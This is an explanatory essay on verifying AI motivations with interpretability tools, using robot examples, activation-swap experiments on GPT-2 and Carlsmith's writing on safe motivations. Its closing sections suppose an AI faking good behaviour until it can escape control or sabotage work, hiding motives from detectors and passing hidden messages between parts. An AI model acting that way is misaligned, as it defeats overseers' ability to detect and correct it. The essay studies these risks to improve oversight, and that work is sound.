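In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing critic of reverse-engineering thanked the team for announcing its pivot openly and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Another commenter objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, and that expecting research to be useful within ten years discourages such work. A third replied that incremental approaches could still greatly reduce the risks from AI, even if none solved the whole problem.

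*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once a team judges its work by performance on tasks, it keeps whatever methods score well, whether or not they explain anything. Its example is natural language autoencoders, in which a verbalizer describes a model's activations in words. The post objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the verbalizer may invent the thoughts auditors want to monitor.

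This objection is especially strong for unknown motives. If a task has a checkable answer, somebody already knows that answer, so teams that select their tools using such tasks will get better at finding the kinds of things researchers think of hiding. Google DeepMind acknowledges a version of this danger. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

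For now, the practical teams have the better case. Complete reverse-engineering would be the most convincing way to rule out a hidden motive, but nobody has come close to it for a frontier model, and companies are releasing these models anyway. The newer tools have found a training fault that nobody suspected and suspicions that a model did not express in its output. Auditors who use these tools should expect to find some unknown motives, but they cannot yet estimate how many they have missed.

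## What a verification would have to show

Finding a planted motive is only part of showing that a system's motivation is inspectable. Researchers would also have to show that the readout measures what it is supposed to measure, that ordinary behaviour depends on what it measures, and that no other motive affects behaviour by a different route. Published methods cover much of this, but researchers developed many of them to study topics such as grammar, gender bias and factual recall. The robot examples below apply these methods to drives, which is a synthesis and not an established protocol.

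### How much of an effect passes through the layer

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a patient who gives up nicotine, where the effect on health may depend on whether the nicotine came from cigarettes, patches or gum. To test a valuation layer, researchers would treat a situation as the cause, the layer as the mediator and the system's action as the outcome.

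Suppose the mapping robot goes to charge in 20% of runs with a full battery and 60% with a low one, so a low battery raises the charging rate by 40 percentage points. Engineers then repeat the low-battery runs but hold the energy urge at its full-battery value, and the robot charges in 50% of them. So 30 of the 40 points remain even when the urge doesn't change. If the effects simply add, the urge accounts for the other 10 points, a quarter of the total.

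The 30 points must reach the robot's behaviour some other way. Suppose a red lamp on the robot lights up when the battery is low, and in dark rooms the camera picks up the glow. The learned policy treats either the glow or a strong energy urge as a reason to charge. If three quarters of the runs take place in dark rooms, the robot charges this often:

| Battery | Energy urge | Dark rooms | Lit rooms | All runs |
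|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | full-battery value | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| low | low-battery value | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| low | full-battery value | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| full | low-battery value | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the bottom row, giving a fully charged robot the urge of a depleted one raises charging from 20% to 60%, which is the full 40-point effect. Taking the urge away from a depleted robot removes only 10 of those points, or a quarter of the effect. Both figures are correct. The 40 points measure what the urge can do alone, and the 10 points measure how much the robot's normal response depends on it.

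*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) brought this analysis to language models, using the kind of indirect effect that gives 40 here. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that, under this definition, the direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear models, where each influence adds a fixed amount. The robot isn't linear, because the glow and the urge can substitute for each other. Its direct and indirect effects add up to 30 + 40 = 70 points, while its total effect is 40.

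Anyone who reports that a layer accounts for some share of an effect should therefore give both figures for each kind of situation. In lit rooms the urge accounts for the whole effect by either calculation, but in dark rooms a depleted robot shows the effect even without the urge. Li and colleagues found a similar gap between steering and removal in their maze experiment.

### Swapping states between runs

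Mediation analysis averages over many runs, so it can hide cases where the layer changes behaviour in the wrong way. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a test that checks individual predictions, the interchange intervention, and used it on language models in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). For the robot, it would work like this:

1. Engineers write down a simple model of how the layer should produce behaviour, such as "serve the larger urge".
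2. They run the robot in two situations and record the energy urge in each.
3. They rerun one situation with the energy urge copied from the other.
4. They make the same swap in the simple model and check that it predicts what the robot did.

Suppose the robot has an energy urge of 1.0 and a knowledge urge of 0.4, so it is on its way to charge. If the engineers copy in an energy urge of 0.2, it should switch to mapping. If they copy in 0.6, it should keep going, because 0.6 is still more than 0.4. A robot that dropped its plan whenever anyone changed the energy urge would pass the first test but fail the second.

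The usual score is the share of swaps in which the network and the simple model agree. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the match only for the pairs of situations tested and doesn't show that it is exact. If every pair came from a lit room, the score could be 100% even if the robot still relied on its lamp in the dark.

Swapping has an advantage over steering, because a copied state is one that the system actually produces. Steering can push a number far outside its normal range, and the system's reaction may then be weak evidence of its ordinary behaviour. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to consider only swaps.

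In a trained network, the state may be spread across thousands of activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a generalised version of the swap for such cases. Along a direction v of length 1, it is

new activations = b + (v · s − v · b) v

where b is the activations in the run that researchers are changing and s is the activations in the run they copy from. Only the component along v comes from the other run. A method called distributed alignment search looks for a v that makes the output change as predicted. But the result mixes two runs, so it may be a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself.

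### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the danger with a network that has only three internal numbers. For an input x, the numbers are (x, 0, x), and they can be called the copy, the dormant number and the carrier. The network then computes

output = 0 × copy + 2 × dormant number + 1 × carrier

The output always equals x, which reaches it through the carrier. Nothing reads the copy. The dormant number could affect the output but is always 0.

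Swapping along a direction that mixes the copy and the dormant number equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the copy from 1 to 3 and the dormant number from 0 to 2. The carrier stays at 1, but the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the carrier had been swapped. The swap used a difference in the copy, which normally has no effect, to change the dormant number, which normally stays constant.

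If x were a battery level and the output were the tendency to charge, a researcher could easily mistake this direction for the robot's energy drive, even though the robot doesn't normally use it. The direction tracks the battery, and swapping it changes behaviour as predicted.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model is given an incomplete sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should complete it with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model uses the order of the names to do this. Makelov and colleagues searched for information about name order in the residual stream, the set of activations that every layer adds to, and in one layer's MLP, a processing block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task.

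They then swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. In the table, a 100% reduction means the swap eliminated the model's average preference for the right name, and a larger reduction means the swap reversed it.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
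| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect the block's output. For the residual stream, it is the part that the components mainly responsible for picking the name do not read. Without this part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the residual stream direction keeps much more. Swapping the whole MLP block makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The strongest evidence against the MLP direction comes from a control in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger.

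They also connect such swaps to editing facts in a model, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Earlier researchers had found that these edits can work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. By the same reasoning, successfully editing a model's motive would not show where the motive is stored.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the supposed illusions as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test for illusions would reject even a correct direction. In the three-number network, swapping the carrier from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1 gives an output of 5. When they remove the disconnected part of that direction, the output is only 1.8, so the obviously correct direction looks illusory.

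That calculation depends on whether the part that Wu and colleagues keep is rescaled. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length 1, and the kept part is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, so the carrier passes, but the misleading direction also passes because what remains of it points the same way. Without rescaling, both directions lose more than half their effect. The test therefore can't single out the right direction in this tiny network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where later layers read hundreds of numbers from the block instead of one.

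Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. They regard a direction that flips 4% of answers as a failure to find anything, and report scores of around 85% in other work. The model's preference for the right name can also halve without changing its answer, for example when that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. They object even more strongly to the experiments on facts, which fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, a test almost any method could pass.

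Makelov and colleagues had already answered some of this. They argue that several components usually share a task, so a block that shifts half the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone. They used different names, objects and sentence templates to fit and test the GPT-2 direction. They concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but think this unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights. In an earlier post, *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, they had acknowledged that calling it an illusion "may be considered a judgment call".

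The two sides later came closer to agreement. Geiger became a co-author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The paper recommends searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which all the information must pass through, and checking more than the final output.

An engineer can use a direction that works through a dormant pathway to change a system's behaviour, but not to learn why the system normally acts as it does. To investigate that, the engineer should at least repeat the search with random weights and swap the whole component as well as the direction. Whether "illusion" is the right word for such a result hardly matters for inspecting motives.

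### Evidence beyond a successful swap

Even with a perfect set of swaps, something else could also be driving the system. To check for influences that bypass the layer, engineers could freeze its state and vary everything else. The robot should keep serving the same need, even if its behaviour changes. For example, it should take a different path if its charger has moved. But if it switches from mapping to charging in a dark room while its urges are frozen, something else is affecting its priorities.

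Engineers can put a rough limit on how common such cases are. If they test 300 randomly chosen situations and find none, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This limit applies only to the kind of situations they sampled, so it would be worth having other people, or an AI system, search deliberately for exceptions.

Researchers also need to repeat the tests with different personas and after further training, without first refitting the readout. Both kinds of change caused problems for Gilg and colleagues' preference probe. If the old readout fails, fitting a new one can help to show why. If a new direction predicts the same preferences, the system probably now represents them along that direction, but if the preferences have changed, it may have acquired a new motive. A company that monitored only the old direction could miss either change.

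The best available evidence that inspectors can find motives they aren't looking for would come from blind trials with motives known only to the organisers. The audits described earlier come close, but a better trial would include some models with no planted motive, and the inspectors would not know how many. Some motives should also be planted by rewarding behaviour in ordinary tasks, without using documents that describe them.

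Models without a planted motive are important because they reveal false alarms. Suppose inspectors detect 80% of planted motives but also report one in 20% of the clean models. If one commercial model in twenty had such a motive, the chance that a report was correct would be

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

Without the clean models, nobody would know the 20% figure, and the inspectors would look much more reliable than they are. The clean models may have natural motives, so someone would have to investigate the apparent false alarms before counting them as mistakes.

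### Which tests are easier for a designed layer

| Test | Designed layer | Discovered layer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label fit? | Easier, because the designers define each number | Researchers must choose a standard and find the signal |
| Does behaviour depend on it? | Easier, because engineers can overwrite one variable | A swap may switch on a dormant pathway |
| Are there routes around it? | Easier only if written code picks the action | The rest of the network is a possible route |
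| Does it survive new personas and training? | The formulas do, but learned inputs may change | Researchers may have to find it again |
| Would inspectors find an unknown motive? | Still hard if learned parts affect the action | Hard throughout |

A designed layer has the greatest advantage when engineers want to change one variable and nothing else. The advantage shrinks wherever a language model supplies the layer's inputs or interprets its outputs. CompanionAgent's nurturing urge could pass every swap test even while a faulty distress detector gave it the wrong numbers.

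Training can also give a network a designed structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes training with interchange interventions to make a network's internal structure match a chosen model. This could plausibly give a learned policy an energy urge in a known place. But a network trained to pass swap tests will tend to pass them, so engineers would need to verify it with kinds of situations and swaps not used in training.

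### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

All these tests share a limitation that Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, considers the central difficulty in controlling an AI system's motivations. Developers can test a system freely only on safe inputs, where it has no real chance of going rogue, for example by escaping their control or sabotaging their work. But they most need to know how it will behave on dangerous inputs, where it does have that chance. If it fails catastrophically there, they may not be able to correct the mistake and try again.

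Predicting how an AI system will behave in a situation where it hasn't been tested wouldn't necessarily be hard. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend would not commit murder given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Carlsmith also imagines training an AI system not to press a button that would give it more computing power. The system never talks to Miami Dolphins fans during training. Developers could first check that it leaves the button alone when it talks to fans of several other football teams also left out of training. If it does, it will probably leave the button alone with Dolphins fans too.

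The step to dangerous inputs may differ from the steps that developers can rehearse. A real opportunity to gain power would be new to the system, and it might expose a weakness that no safe test revealed. The 1% limit from the 300 random situations would not apply, because none of them included such an opportunity.

A system might also fake good behaviour. One that wanted power and understood its circumstances would have a reason to follow instructions until it could succeed, and until then it would look just like a safe one. Carlsmith's plan therefore has four steps:

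1. Make sure the system follows instructions on safe inputs.
2. Make sure it isn't faking.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until there is good reason to trust it on the dangerous inputs it will meet.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Carlsmith is most worried about faking, because behavioural tests have trouble detecting a capable faker.

Developers could try to get around the problem with a fake opportunity to go rogue, but a system cleverer than they are may recognise that it is fake. Transparency tools might help by directly changing what the system believes, which Carlsmith compares to inducing a convincing hallucination. The swaps described above are a primitive version of this, since they make part of a network behave as if it were in another situation.

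A reliable readout of motivation could also show that a system was obeying only because it expected someone to be watching, and help developers predict what the system would do with an opportunity they can't safely offer. They would still have to know how the motive applied to that opportunity, since a drive to finish tasks might be harmless until breaking the rules became the easiest way to finish one.

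If developers train a system until their detector for bad motives stops raising alarms, they may only teach the system to hide those motives from the detector. Carlsmith thinks this is much less likely if they use the detector only to check the results of training. Developers should therefore keep some of an inspectable layer's tests out of training, even though training on them would quickly improve the score.

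Carlsmith doubts that transparency will be complete. Current methods are far from showing that they capture everything important, and a very capable system might think in concepts that people cannot understand. More of an agent's reasoning would be visible if it were built from opaque parts that communicate in readable text, much like the designed layers around language models. But the parts might pursue their own goals or pass each other hidden messages, and the readable version might be slower or more expensive.

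Safety may still require less than full understanding of a system's motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that these motives could be quite alien as long as the system rejects opportunities to go rogue on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Verification could then focus on whether the system reliably does so. Alien motives would make this harder to verify, though, because people would find it harder to predict how such motives apply in a new case.
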